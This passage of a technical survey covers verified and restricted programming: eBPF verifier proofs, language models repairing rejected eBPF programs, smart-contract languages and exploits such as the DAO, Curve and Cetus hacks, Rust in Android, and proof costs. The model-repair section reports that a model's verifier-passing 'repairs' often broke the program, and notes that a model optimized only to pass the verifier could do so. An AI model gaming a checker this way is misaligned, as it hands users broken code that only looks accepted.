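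In Sun's example, a program takes an arbitrary 32-bit number and shifts it right by 31 places, copying the sign bit, so the result is 0 or −1. It then takes the bitwise AND of that result and −134, which gives 0 or −134. The program also has a branch for the value −136, which can never occur. The verifier's ranges and bit pattern allow −136, so it followed the branch and rejected the program for reading an empty register there. The prover needed 715 steps and about 17 kilobytes to rule the branch out, compared with 33 steps and 852 bytes for the 800-byte buffer.

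With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The largest proof, at 8.4 megabytes, took under three seconds to check. The 512 programs came from a collection of 1,588 compiled files, many of them built from the same source with different settings. In a later message, Sun explains that files counted as different if the verifier took a different number of steps or states to analyse them. Many of the rejections may therefore be alike, and the 79% success rate describes this collection better than false rejections in general.

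BCF makes the kernel trust about 5,000 lines of proof checker instead of a prover with more than 500,000, but Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker when they tried to prove it correct. For some proof steps, the checker accepted any conclusion the proof stated. Another bug was a rule for comparing products that holds for ordinary integers but not for machine arithmetic. In signed 8-bit numbers, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0 × 2. Using this one false statement, the researchers built a 13-step proof that the checker would accept for any formula. An attacker could have used it to get an unsafe program past a failed check.

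Their replacement, Keel, is about 6,600 lines of C. They proved in Lean that it accepts only valid proofs, never misuses memory, and runs in time proportional to the size of its input. The two proofs that connect the C code to the Lean version and bound its resource use total about 65,000 lines, or about ten per line of C. Keel accepted every valid proof that the old checker did, and 16 more. It was also 1.3 times as fast overall, mainly because it stores each expression only once. The part of the verifier that writes the formulas has not been proved correct.

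BCF still relies on the old verifier for loops. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype from the Technical University of Munich in which each program comes with its loop invariants, so the kernel only has to check them. Early experiments suggest that this is especially fast for large programs, but the prototype handles only a subset of eBPF. An earlier project tried to supply full proofs for eBPF and ended after the proofs turned out to be very large.

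### Language models repairing rejected programs

Repairing rejected programs might suit language models well, because the verifier immediately accepts or rejects each attempt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 75 faulty programs, 35 of which they had cut down from open-source projects. They counted a repair as successful only if the program loaded into the kernel and passed tests of whether it still did its job.

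They gave each model either the verifier's raw log or the output of their own tool, bpfix, which searches the log for the point where a needed fact was lost. The table shows how many of the 75 programs each model repaired:

| Model | Raw log, one try | bpfix, one try | Raw log, with a retry | bpfix, with a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 38 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 38 | 30 | 44 |
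| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 8 | – | 10 |

None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, so the rates probably understate what AI could do by then. The gain from bpfix suggests that the verifier's messages, which also confuse people, cause part of the difficulty.

On its first try with the raw log, GLM 5.2 produced 64 programs that the verifier accepted, but only 28 were correct repairs. Of the rest, 11 failed the functional tests and 25 failed the tests of whether the repair preserved the program's intended meaning. A model optimized only to pass the verifier could therefore succeed while breaking the program, because the verifier has no specification of what the program is meant to do.

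## Smart-contract languages that leave features out

When the verifier wrongly rejects an eBPF program, the developer loses some time, but a smart contract with a bug can lose all the money its users have put into it, sometimes within minutes.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in sync. It can hold money, and anyone can run its public functions by sending a transaction. On Ethereum, the most widely used platform for contracts, each step of a program costs a small fee called gas. If a transaction hits an error or runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes its changes, but the sender still pays the fee.

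Attackers can read a contract's code, rehearse an attack on a private copy and then take the money anonymously. Nobody can normally reverse the transaction, and developers usually can't edit a contract on the blockchain unless they planned for this. But contracts are easier to verify than most software. *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* (Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2021) points out that they are short, run in a well-defined, isolated environment and seldom do two things at once. Several groups have therefore designed contract languages without the features that caused trouble in Solidity, Ethereum's main language.

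### Reentrancy and the DAO

This Solidity contract works as a simple bank:

```
contract Bank {
  mapping(address => uint) balance;
  function deposit() public payable { balance[msg.sender] += msg.value; }
  function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = balance[msg.sender];
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
    balance[msg.sender] = 0;
  }
}
```

The withdraw function looks up the caller's balance, sends that much Ether (Ethereum's currency), checks that the transfer worked, and sets the balance to zero. But if the caller is a contract, sending it Ether also runs some of its code, and Bank pauses at line 6 until that code finishes.

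Suppose other people have deposited 10 Ether, and an attacker's contract deposits 1 more.

1. The attacker's contract calls withdraw. Bank reads a balance of 1 and sends 1 Ether.
2. The payment runs the attacker's code, which calls withdraw again.
3. The first call hasn't reached line 8, so the balance is still 1, and Bank sends another Ether.
4. This repeats until Bank is empty. The attacker's code then stops calling, and each of the 11 unfinished calls sets the balance to zero.

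The attacker leaves with 11 Ether. In June 2016 somebody used this technique, called reentrancy, against The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract. The thief took 3.6 million Ether, then worth more than $50 million. Ethereum's developers undid the theft by changing the ledger's rules, but some users objected so strongly that they kept running the old version.

Moving line 8 above line 6 would make Bank safe, because the balance would already be zero by the second call. This doesn't work when a function needs a result from another contract before it can update its own records. The alternative is a lock, a flag that a function sets when it starts and clears when it finishes. If the flag is already set, the function doesn't run. In Solidity, both defences depend on the programmer remembering to use them.

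### Bounded loops in Vyper and Clarity

Vyper, a Python-like language for Ethereum, and Clarity, the language of the Stacks blockchain, both forbid recursion and unbounded loops. According to Vyper's documentation, each loop must have a maximum number of iterations known at compile time. Hiro, a Stacks tool company, explains that Clarity programmers can loop only with map, filter and fold. These operations apply a function to each item of a list, and every list has a declared maximum length. In both languages, tools can therefore calculate the most gas a call could use.

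This protects contracts from getting stuck. Stacks' *Understanding Clarity's Decidability* gives the example of GovernMental, an Ethereum game that had to delete a table before it could pay out. The table grew so large that deleting it needed more gas than Ethereum allowed in a block. An attacker could deliberately cause the same failure in a similar contract by filling its table with entries.

Neither language can express a function that pays everyone in a table of unlimited size. Stacks calls such a function an anti-pattern and suggests letting users collect their own shares. This seems right, because the Solidity version would stop working once the table grew too long. Other programs are possible but awkward to write. For example, to find the greatest common divisor of two 32-bit numbers, a Clarity programmer could fold over a dummy list of about 50 items, used only to count the passes.

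A contract can be certain to finish and still pay the wrong person, so Stacks goes too far when it also claims that anyone can tell from Clarity code exactly what a program will do.

Vyper leaves out several other features to help code reviewers. It has no class inheritance, no overloaded functions, and no modifiers, which let a Solidity programmer write a check once and attach it to many functions. These omissions make it harder to hide surprising behaviour, but programmers have to repeat more code. Trail of Bits' *Watch Your Language* (2019) reported that Vyper programmers couldn't import logic from another file or have one contract create another. Vyper has since added imports.

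Vyper also checks all arithmetic for overflow. Trail of Bits found that, for one simple counter, the checks added two unnecessary storage reads, which used extra gas. Vyper programmers couldn't remove the reads by hand, because the language has no inline assembly. Vyper's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs people who need the missing features to Solidity.

### Making reentrancy impossible

Vyper has a built-in reentrancy lock, which a programmer applies by marking a function `@nonreentrant`. This is easier than writing a lock, but the programmer still has to remember to use it. The Clarity language forbids reentrancy altogether. According to Stacks' *Clarity*, programmers must also handle the success or failure of every call to another contract, so a failed payment can't go unnoticed.

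The ban also rules out harmless callbacks. For example, a lender's contract might send coins to a borrower, run the borrower's code, and rely on that code to call the lender's repay function before the transaction ends. In Clarity that call would be reentrancy, so the lender needs another way to check that the coins came back.

Scilla, the main language of the Zilliqa blockchain, prevents the attack by separating computation from communication. When a Scilla contract receives a message, it finishes its calculations and updates its records before any other contract runs. A Scilla version of Bank would therefore always set the balance to zero before the attacker's code ran. *Scilla* (2018) shows how to translate a contract into Coq (now Rocq) and prove safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens).

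Scilla makes it awkward for a contract to use a result from another contract. To buy something at the current price, a contract has to send a request to an exchange and stop. A second function then handles the reply, using values the first one saved, and the price may have changed by then. Scilla also ran slowly at first, because Zilliqa's computers interpreted its source code directly. *Compiling a Higher-Order Smart Contract Language to LLVM* (2020) describes a compiler meant to speed it up.

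Michelson, the language of the Tezos blockchain, likewise delays calls to other contracts until the current one has finished. Its designers also wanted to make proofs easier, so they gave it a small set of typed instructions that take their inputs from the top of a stack and leave their results there. The type checker determines the type of everything on the stack at each point in the program.

Even simple arithmetic is hard to write this way, because values have positions instead of names. Most people write Tezos contracts in an easier language, such as SmartPy, and compile them to Michelson. Bartoletti and others chose SmartPy to represent Tezos when they compared six contract languages. The stack also doesn't suit every kind of checking. *Slither* (2019), which presents a tool for finding bugs in Solidity code without running it, describes Michelson as less suitable for such analysis than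 the tool's own intermediate language.

Move prevents reentrancy by leaving out dynamic dispatch. Meta created the language for Diem, a digital currency it later abandoned, and the Sui and Aptos blockchains now use versions of it. In the original design, the compiler can determine which function every call will reach, and modules can't depend on each other in a circle, so a call can never come back to an unfinished function. Line 6 of Bank couldn't be written in such a language, because it runs whatever code the recipient has.

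An exchange written in Solidity can trade tokens created years after it was, because it calls each token's own transfer function. An exchange written in Move can't call code that its author has never seen, so tokens have to share a common module. This makes it hard to support a token with an unusual rule, such as a fee on every transfer.

Move also protects assets themselves. In Bank, money is a number in a table, and a programmer could mistakenly add it to one account without subtracting it from another. A Move programmer can declare a type of coin that no code may copy or discard. A function that receives such a coin has to store it or pass it on, and the compiler rejects the program if any path through the function does neither. Only the module that defines the coin can create or destroy one. These rules prevent programmers from accidentally duplicating or losing coins. They also make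 some ordinary habits awkward, since a function can't overwrite an old coin with a new one, or return early, without first storing the old coin or passing it on.

### The Move Prover

These guarantees come from the language and need no specification. To check anything specific to one contract, programmers can use the Move Prover, which Dill and colleagues built at Meta. Their example is a function that transfers money between accounts. In simplified notation, its specification is:

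```
transfer(sender, receiver, amount)
  aborts if  sender = receiver
  aborts if  balance(sender) < amount
  aborts if  balance(receiver) + amount > 2⁶⁴ − 1
  ensures    balance(sender)   = old balance(sender) − amount
  ensures    balance(receiver) = old balance(receiver) + amount

always:  every balance ≥ the minimum balance
always:  no single update lowers a balance by more than the limit
```

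The "aborts if" lines list the cases in which the transfer must fail. The last two lines are global invariants, which apply to every account and every function that can change an account.

The prover rejects this example because the specification doesn't mention that reading an account also fails if the account doesn't exist, and because the code never checks the minimum balance or the limit. For each error, the prover prints input values and the steps that lead to it. The programmer then corrects the specification or adds the missing checks. As in SPARK, the proof itself is automatic.

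Early versions of the tool often ran out of time, especially when the code or specification was wrong and the programmer needed a counterexample to find the mistake. Dill and colleagues credit three changes for the improvement. One relies on Move's borrow checker, which prevents harmful aliasing much as SPARK's ownership rule does. The prover can therefore treat a call that changes x through a reference as if it were x = increment(x). AI models have since helped researchers write a proof about the borrow checker.

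The second change was to check each invariant right after any instruction that could break it, instead of at the end of the function. One instruction changes very little, so the formulas are simpler, and the prover can assume the invariant almost everywhere else. Programmers can suspend the check for a few lines if they need to update two related values in turn. The third change was to verify generic code separately for each relevant type, so that the automatic prover doesn't have to reason about types as well as values.

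The code for managing accounts and currencies on Diem had about 8,800 lines of Move and 6,500 lines of specification, counting comments in both. The prover checked all of it in a few minutes, and Diem's developers accepted changes to the code only after they passed. The largest module, with 2,554 lines, took 7.3 seconds. A year earlier, the prover had taken 9.9 seconds on a smaller version of that module, with some of its most complex functions left out.

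Dill and colleagues concede that good specifications are still too hard to write, and that their own were longer than they should have been. They also wanted tools to check whether a specification was complete.

### Two large losses

Vyper lets functions share a named lock. If a contract's deposit and withdraw functions use the same lock, neither can start while the other is running, so an attacker who is partway through one can't re-enter the contract through the other. The compiler has to store a single flag for both functions, but three versions of Vyper released in 2021 gave each function its own flag. The lock still prevented an attacker from re-entering the same function, but not from entering the other one.

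The post-mortem by Vyper's developers traces the error to a long rewrite of the compiler. One version stored locks in the same place as ordinary data, and a user noticed when tests for another project failed. While fixing this, the developers removed the code that made locks with the same name share a flag. They had no test for a lock shared by two functions. Four months later they fixed the problem, but they described the first repair as a fix for wasted storage, and nobody warned the owners of contracts that already contained the faulty locks.

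Attackers exploited those contracts, many of which belonged to Curve, a large exchange, on 30 July 2023. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows decompiled code in which the function for adding money keeps its flag in storage slot 0 and the function for removing money uses slot 2. An attacker could therefore begin a withdrawal and, when the Ether arrived, make a deposit before the exchange had finished updating its records. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, estimates that attackers took about $70 million from various projects, and that the final loss was about $52 million because friendly hackers rescued some of the money. DefiLlama, which tracks funds held in contracts, puts the loss at Curve at $61.7 million.

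The programmers had used the lock correctly, so even a perfect review of their source code would have missed the bug. The compiler had shown earlier signs of being unreliable. ConsenSys Diligence's *Vyper Preliminary Security Review* (2019) describes an infinite loop that reviewers created despite the ban. The reviewers also found that the function for choosing the smaller of two numbers could treat 2²⁵⁵ as a very large negative number, depending on the order of its arguments.

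Stacks says one reason it interprets the source code of Clarity contracts directly is that compilers can have bugs. An interpreter can have bugs too, but fixing it fixes every contract at once, whereas contracts already compiled by a faulty compiler stay faulty.

The other loss was larger and didn't involve reentrancy. On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange written in Move on the Sui blockchain. BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) calls it the largest hack of that year in decentralised finance (lending and trading through smart contracts).

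The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* summarises a report in which Cetus blames a faulty overflow check in a shared maths library. The library had to multiply a number n by 2⁶⁴ and store the result in 256 bits, which is safe only if n is below 2¹⁹². According to ChainCatcher, the check compared n with the wrong constant, equal to 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹², so almost every unsafe number passed.

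Move stops a transaction when an ordinary addition or multiplication overflows, but the library multiplied by shifting the number 64 places to the left, and a shift silently drops any bits that don't fit. Shifting 2¹⁹² + 1 should give 2²⁵⁶ + 2⁶⁴, but only 2⁶⁴ remains. Cetus used the result to calculate how much a depositor had to pay. The attacker paid almost nothing, received credit for an enormous deposit, and withdrew other people's tokens. QuillAudits' *Cetus Protocol Exploit* (2025) reports that about $62 million reached Ethereum. Sui's operators froze most of the rest.

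Formal verification could have caught this mistake. Integers in Move's specification language have no size limit, so a programmer could have specified in one line that the function either reports an overflow or returns exactly n × 2⁶⁴. A sound prover would not have accepted that specification, because it was false for this function. But Move doesn't require specifications, and its built-in protections cover coins and references, not the formula for the price of a deposit.

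### How much money each language holds

The usual measure of adoption is total value locked, the dollar value of the assets deposited in contracts. These figures are from late 2026, except those for Tezos and Zilliqa, which are from July:

| Language | Where it runs | Value locked |
|---|---|---|
| Solidity and Vyper | Ethereum and compatible blockchains | At most $66.1 billion |
| Move | Sui | $408 million |
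| Clarity | Stacks | $49 million |
| Move | Aptos | $37 million |
| Michelson | Tezos | $21 million |
| Scilla | Zilliqa | Under $1.3 million |

The first figure comes from DefiLlama's *EVM chain rankings by TVL*, and the figures for Sui, Stacks and Aptos come from the same site. The last two come from CoinGecko's *Top Blockchains by Total Value Locked (TVL)*, where Zilliqa isn't in the top 100. Such estimates are rough; in July, for example, CoinGecko put Aptos at $110 million, three times DefiLlama's later figure.

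Vyper's share is harder to separate, but most of its value is in Curve, which DefiLlama puts at $914 million. Adding all of Curve's value to that of the other restricted languages gives about $1.4 billion, or roughly 2% of the total.

Much of this gap has little to do with language design. Sui's own currency was priced at $3.39 when the value locked on Sui reached a record $2.6 billion (Jaupi, *Sui TVL Hits Record $2.6 Billion Amid DeFi Growth*). By December 2026 the price had dropped by 81% and the value locked by 84%, so the fall in value locked probably reflects the market far more than anybody's opinion of Move.

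The fairest comparison is between Solidity and Vyper, because both run on Ethereum and can reach the same users. Blockworks' *From promise to niche* reports that Vyper's share of value locked fell from 30% in August 2020 to 7.6% at the start of 2023, 2.2% a year later, and about 1% by late 2024. The compiler bug can't explain most of this decline, because the share had already fallen by three-quarters before the attack. Blockworks points to Solidity having more tools, libraries and experienced programmers, and to the decline of Curve. Vyper's developers were also short of money.

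Old contracts add to Solidity's lead. *Programming Languages Securing Ethereum's Value* (Lehmann, 2026) finds that contracts written in an early version of Solidity still hold a disproportionate share of the money because nobody has replaced them. Solidity has also become safer without becoming a restricted language. Version 0.8 added automatic overflow checks, a protection that Vyper had offered first.

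Expressivity probably matters too, since Vyper's own documentation sends some programmers to Solidity, but these figures can't show how much.

Solidity programmers who want proofs can use the compiler's built-in checker, which treats a program's own "require" and "assert" statements as its specification. According to Dill and colleagues, in 2021 it couldn't check rules about every account, such as the minimum-balance rule in the Move example. Programmers can also pay firms such as Certora to verify their contracts, usually at a price negotiated for each project. For a contract that holds billions of dollars, paying for verification may be cheaper than giving up Solidity's libraries and programmers.

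## How the costs compare across projects

A firm deciding whether to prove part of its software needs to know whether the proof will cost more than it saves. In principle the sum is simple:

```
total cost  =  writing + specifying + proving + upkeep
               − testing avoided − failures avoided
```

Projects have measured some kinds of work much better than others. Proving has the best records, because teams that publish a proof usually count the person-years it took. The seL4 team also recorded how long its programmers took to write the kernel, but nobody wrote a version without a proof in mind to compare it with, so it is uncertain how the restrictions affected that time. Specifying is hard to separate from proving. *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of experts using the proof tools F* and Verus, found that they changed their specifications when a proof got stuck, either to fix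 mistakes or to simplify the proof. For upkeep, there are figures for individual changes to seL4 but no yearly totals.

The savings are even harder to compare. On SHOLIS, proof found more faults per day than unit testing did, but the team did both, so the data don't show what dropping some tests would have saved. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) points out that avoided failures leave little evidence, because somebody finds a bug, fixes it, and then nothing happens. The paper cites an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022, but that figure doesn't show how many of those failures a proof would have prevented.

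The formula also leaves out lost speed, which increases spending on processors. If programmers find a workaround for a forbidden idiom, it adds to the work of writing the code. If they abandon the program instead, the loss isn't recorded anywhere.

### Safe Rust

Safe Rust requires the least effort of any checkable subset in wide use, because programmers write no specification or proof. Rust is a language for the low-level work traditionally done in C and C++, and its compiler enforces memory safety everywhere outside blocks marked "unsafe".

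The compiler relies on ownership, a rule like the one SPARK uses for pointers. Each value has one owner, assigning the value to another variable normally transfers ownership, and the program frees the value's memory when its owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but at any moment there may be either several references that only read it or a single one that can change it. The compiler therefore rejects these lines:

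```
let mut scores = vec![5, 8];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(7);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the list to read its first item. The third adds an item, which may move the list to a larger piece of memory and leave `first` pointing to freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program. Rust would reject these lines even if the list had enough room to stay where it was, so its ownership rules also cause false rejections.

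Google's Android team has published the most useful data. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, against an industry norm of about 70%. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so their share did not shrink only because other flaws multiplied. Rust also seems to have saved labour. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

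Google limited the comparison to its own Android developers, many of whom write both Rust and C++, but it didn't assign people or tasks at random. Stronger programmers may prefer Rust, and teams may choose it for new components while their C++ changes touch old code that is easier to break. The advantage in review time grew sharply between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to growing expertise, so a firm new to Rust would probably see a smaller advantage at first. Google also gives no figures for how long the code takes to write.

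The most dramatic claim is that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line. Google had found one potential vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The flaw was in unsafe code in an image library, and Google fixed it before release. One flaw is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and people have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code, but the gap is too large for either problem to matter much. Even if 99 out of every 100 flaws in the Rust code were still undiscovered, it would have 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the older rate.

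Rust's unsafe blocks, which allow operations the compiler can't check, have done less damage in Android than one might expect. They make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. At the historical rate for C and C++, that much code would contain about 200 flaws. Vander Stoep suggests the damage has been limited partly because reviewers read unsafe blocks more carefully. Most of Rust's checks also still apply inside them.

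### Four strengths of guarantee

Safe Rust guarantees much less than a full proof does. This table sets it beside the other approaches:

| | Type-checked (safe Rust, Move) | Automatically verified (eBPF) | Contract-proved (SPARK, Move Prover) | Fully proved by hand (seL4, CompCert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Memory safety; in Move, also no copied or lost coins | Memory safety, termination, release of locks | Anything from no run-time errors to functional correctness | Functional correctness |
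| Expressivity lost | Shared pointers that can write; in Move, calls to unknown code | Large programs, long loops, most linked structures | In SPARK, shared pointers, goto, functions with side effects | A few features of C; in seL4, proofs for several cores |
| Labour | Learning the rules | Rewriting rejected programs | 7% of the work on SHOLIS | seL4: 11 person-years, 20 with tools; CompCert: 6 by 2018 |
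| Running speed | Rust is close to C++, with some checks at run time | No memory checks at run time | SPARK is close to C | seL4: messages 10% slower than a rival's; CompCert: small programs 26% slower than with GCC |
| Upkeep | Recompiling | New kernels can reject old programs | New provers can fail on old proofs | seL4: from days to 2 person-years per change |

Stronger guarantees take more labour, but the loss of expressivity doesn't rise with them. eBPF programmers write no proofs and face the tightest restrictions, while the seL4 team kept most of C, which required more proof work.

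A restricted language can also make proving code by hand less work. The seL4 group designed Cogent, a small functional language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C matches the source. Gernot Heiser describes a trial on a file system in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog microkerneldude. Proving two of its operations took 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4, but the two operations came to only 500 lines, and Heiser warns that small proofs take disproportionately less effort. Programmers also had to write some data structures separately in C and prove them by hand. The Cogent file systems moved data as fast as hand-written C ones but used about twice as much processor time.

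### What a proved line costs

The best-known cost figure for formally verified software is $362 per line. Klein and colleagues calculated it by dividing the cost of seL4's 22.7 person-years of work by its 8,700 lines of C, which implies about $139,000 per person-year. The figure includes writing the kernel and building the proof tools. They estimated that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years, which works out to $127 per line. The later security proofs for seL4 added $78 per line.

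Another common figure, $200 to $400 per line for high-assurance systems, comes from the same project. In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) started from the $362 and the $78, which total slightly more than $400, and assumed that repeating the work would cost about half as much. They worked for General Dynamics, which planned to use seL4 in its products, and NICTA, which had created it.

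Both groups compare seL4 with certified software. An industry rule of thumb puts the cost at $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. That figure covers certification as well as development, while the seL4 figures exclude the cost of an official evaluation. This difference makes seL4 look like better value than it would in a like-for-like comparison, though its proofs do provide more rigorous evidence than EAL6 requires. Heiser traces a similar figure to Green Hills, a company that sells a high-assurance kernel, and dates it to about 2006. The seL4 team's first paper mistakenly gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which made the comparison ten times more favorable to seL4.

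Comparisons with ordinary software vary more. Members of the team have said that proved software costs twice as much, two to three times as much, or five times as much. The difference mostly comes from what they count, in person-years:

| Comparison | Proved | Unproved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything spent on seL4, against a standard cost model | 22.7 | 4 | 5.7 |
| seL4 without reusable tools, against the Pistachio kernel | 13.7 | 6 | 2.3 |
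| Estimated repeat, against the cost model | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |

Potts and colleagues call $200 per line comparable to the cost of similar low-assurance software, but the cost model's estimate of 4 person-years comes to only $64 per line.

### Proof-to-code ratios and the size of the specification

Researchers often compare projects by their proof-to-code ratios. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser calls the ratio meaningless, using a sorting routine as an example. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order and have the right length, the proof is fairly short. The proof is much longer if the output must also contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The code is the same in both cases, so the more useful proof has the worse ratio.

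The size of the statement proved is a better guide, based on two studies by the seL4 group. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) examined nine projects related to the kernel and found that effort grows in proportion to a proof's length. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas from six proof projects and found that a proof's length grows with the square of the statement's size. They measured size by the number of different definitions a statement uses, including those that its definitions depend on.

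An earlier study found that the amount of code for each seL4 system call was proportional to the length of its specification. It also tested function points, a standard estimate of a program's size based on what it does for users, but they predicted neither code size nor specification length. Together, the three studies suggest that doubling a system's size quadruples the work of proving it correct.

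The quadratic pattern is a plausible rule of thumb, but it's too weak to base a customer's price quote on. The studies measured different things, and the relationship varied widely between projects. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* mentions a wider check of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs, where the pattern fitted only about 50 well. Many of the best fits were software proofs.

If the rule holds, no single price per line can be right for systems of all sizes, because a system twice the size of seL4 would cost about twice as much per line to prove.

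Heiser's post includes figures for six systems, in thousands of lines. The last column divides the proof by the square of the specification, so equally efficient projects should score about the same if the rule holds:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (by hand) | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS (by hand) | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
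| SeKVM (by hand) | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad (automatic) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed system A (automatic) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Unnamed system B (automatic) | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

seL4 looks like the least efficient project by proof-to-code ratio, but by the last column it does slightly better than SeKVM and far better than CertiKOS. Automatic provers still seem to save work, except on system A, which may be so small that fixed overhead dominates. Six systems are too few to settle much, though, and Heiser is defending a kernel he helped create. Even the raw counts are disputable: Heiser counts 165,000 lines of hand-written proof for seL4 and says tools generated the rest of the 200,000 usually cited, whereas his own research group, Trustworthy Systems, describes all 200,000 as hand-written.

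### An estimate for a 10,000-line component

A component of 10,000 lines is close to seL4 in size, so estimating its cost takes little extrapolation. The figures below are for human labour before AI models began writing proofs. (In 2026, agents verified the small teaching kernel xv6 in 102 days for under $3,000 in subscriptions, according to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*.) The assumptions are:

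- **Ordinary code** takes 5 person-years, slightly more than the cost model predicts for seL4.
- **Type-checked code** saves 5% if review is a fifth of the work and shrinks by a quarter, as at Google. A team new to the language might instead need 20% longer.
- **Automatically verified code** takes 10% to 50% longer to write. This is a guess, because nobody has measured it. A checker like eBPF's would also force programmers to split the component up, and might rule out its data structures altogether.
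- **Contract-proved code** needs half a person-year of proof at the SHOLIS rate, which was 16 person-months for 27,000 lines. The high figure assumes full functional correctness with seven lines of contracts and ghost code per line of code, as in SPARK's red-black tree library. At the seL4 team's pace of 15,000 lines of proof per person-year, that takes 4.7 person-years.
- **Fully proved code** needs 7 person-years of proof if experts already have the tools, based on the seL4 team's estimate for a repeat. A first attempt needs 24, made up of 9 for tools and the rest of seL4's proof effort scaled up by the square of the size.
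- **Proof upkeep** covers five years. For a full proof, the low figure assumes ten small optimisations a year, and the high one assumes a yearly change as disruptive as seL4's reply capabilities. Contract proofs need proportionally less. Automatically verified code needs up to a month a year, which is another guess.

| Person-years | Writing | Specifying and proving | Proof upkeep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
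| Ordinary code | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Type-checked | 4.8–6 | 0 | 0 | 4.8–6 |
| Automatically verified | 5.5–7.5 | 0 | 0–0.4 | 5.5–7.9 |
| Contract-proved | 5 | 0.5–4.7 | 0–1.5 | 5.5–11 |
| Fully proved by hand | 5 | 7–24 | 0.5–5 | 12.5–34 |

The totals don't subtract savings from reduced testing or avoided failures, but they show how large those savings must be for a proof to pay for itself. At seL4's labour costs, a full proof has to save about $1 million to $4 million. Contract proofs have to save about $70,000 to $830,000. The exchange Cetus lost $223 million because of one wrong constant, which is far more than even the most expensive proof would have cost. A company that can repair its website within an hour of a crash may never recover the cost of a full proof.

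### Which projects get proved

These estimates come from projects that finished their proofs and published the results, and most had chosen software that suited proof. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analyses 29 of 30 interviews with people who prove software correct. Asked when verification is worthwhile, 22 mentioned how critical the software is, and 11 thought it feasible or useful only where the requirements are clear. Some also wanted code that rarely changes or that stands on its own. Ten questioned whether the benefits justify the cost, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive", even though the interviewees had good reason to like the method, since 17 of the 30 develop verification tools.

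Stability matters because any change to the software can require changes to its proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes a 1979 critique by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, which predicted that a fanatical researcher might spend years on a proof "if he could be assured that the software would remain stable". In his 2016 slides, Klein quotes a colleague on the seL4 project: "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever."

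Unfinished projects rarely appear in cost comparisons. The UCLA team that tried to verify a kernel in the 1970s spent 5 person-years and completed 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. A German project, Verisoft-XT, tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine. According to Klein and colleagues, the team eventually gave up and demonstrated some of its techniques on a much smaller program.

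Published projects also had unusually good staff. The seL4 programmers wrote their kernel in about half the time that the cost model predicts. If ordinary engineers also took twice as long over the proof, the low estimate for a fully proved component would rise from 12.5 person-years to about 20. Better automation doesn't remove the need for expertise. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic prover, and report that such tools remain rare in industry because they take so much effort to apply.

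Some of the bias runs the other way. The first teams had to invent methods and build libraries that later ones could reuse.

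## What a proof leaves out

Software with a full proof can still fail. The specification may be wrong, so a program that meets it still does the wrong thing. The proof may rest on a false assumption about the hardware, the network or the language's support code. The failure may also start in code the proof doesn't cover, such as eBPF's helper functions.

Specifications can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. The sorting specification that allowed an empty list is still too weak after somebody adds a requirement about length:

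```
sort(A) returns B
  ensures  length(B) = length(A)
  ensures  B[i] ≤ B[i+1]  for every i below length(B)
```

A program that always returns a list of zeros meets this specification, and a sound checker would accept a proof that it does. To rule this out, the specification should require B to contain the same numbers as A, each appearing the same number of times. Requiring only that every number in A appear in B, and every number in B appear in A, would still allow a program to turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2.

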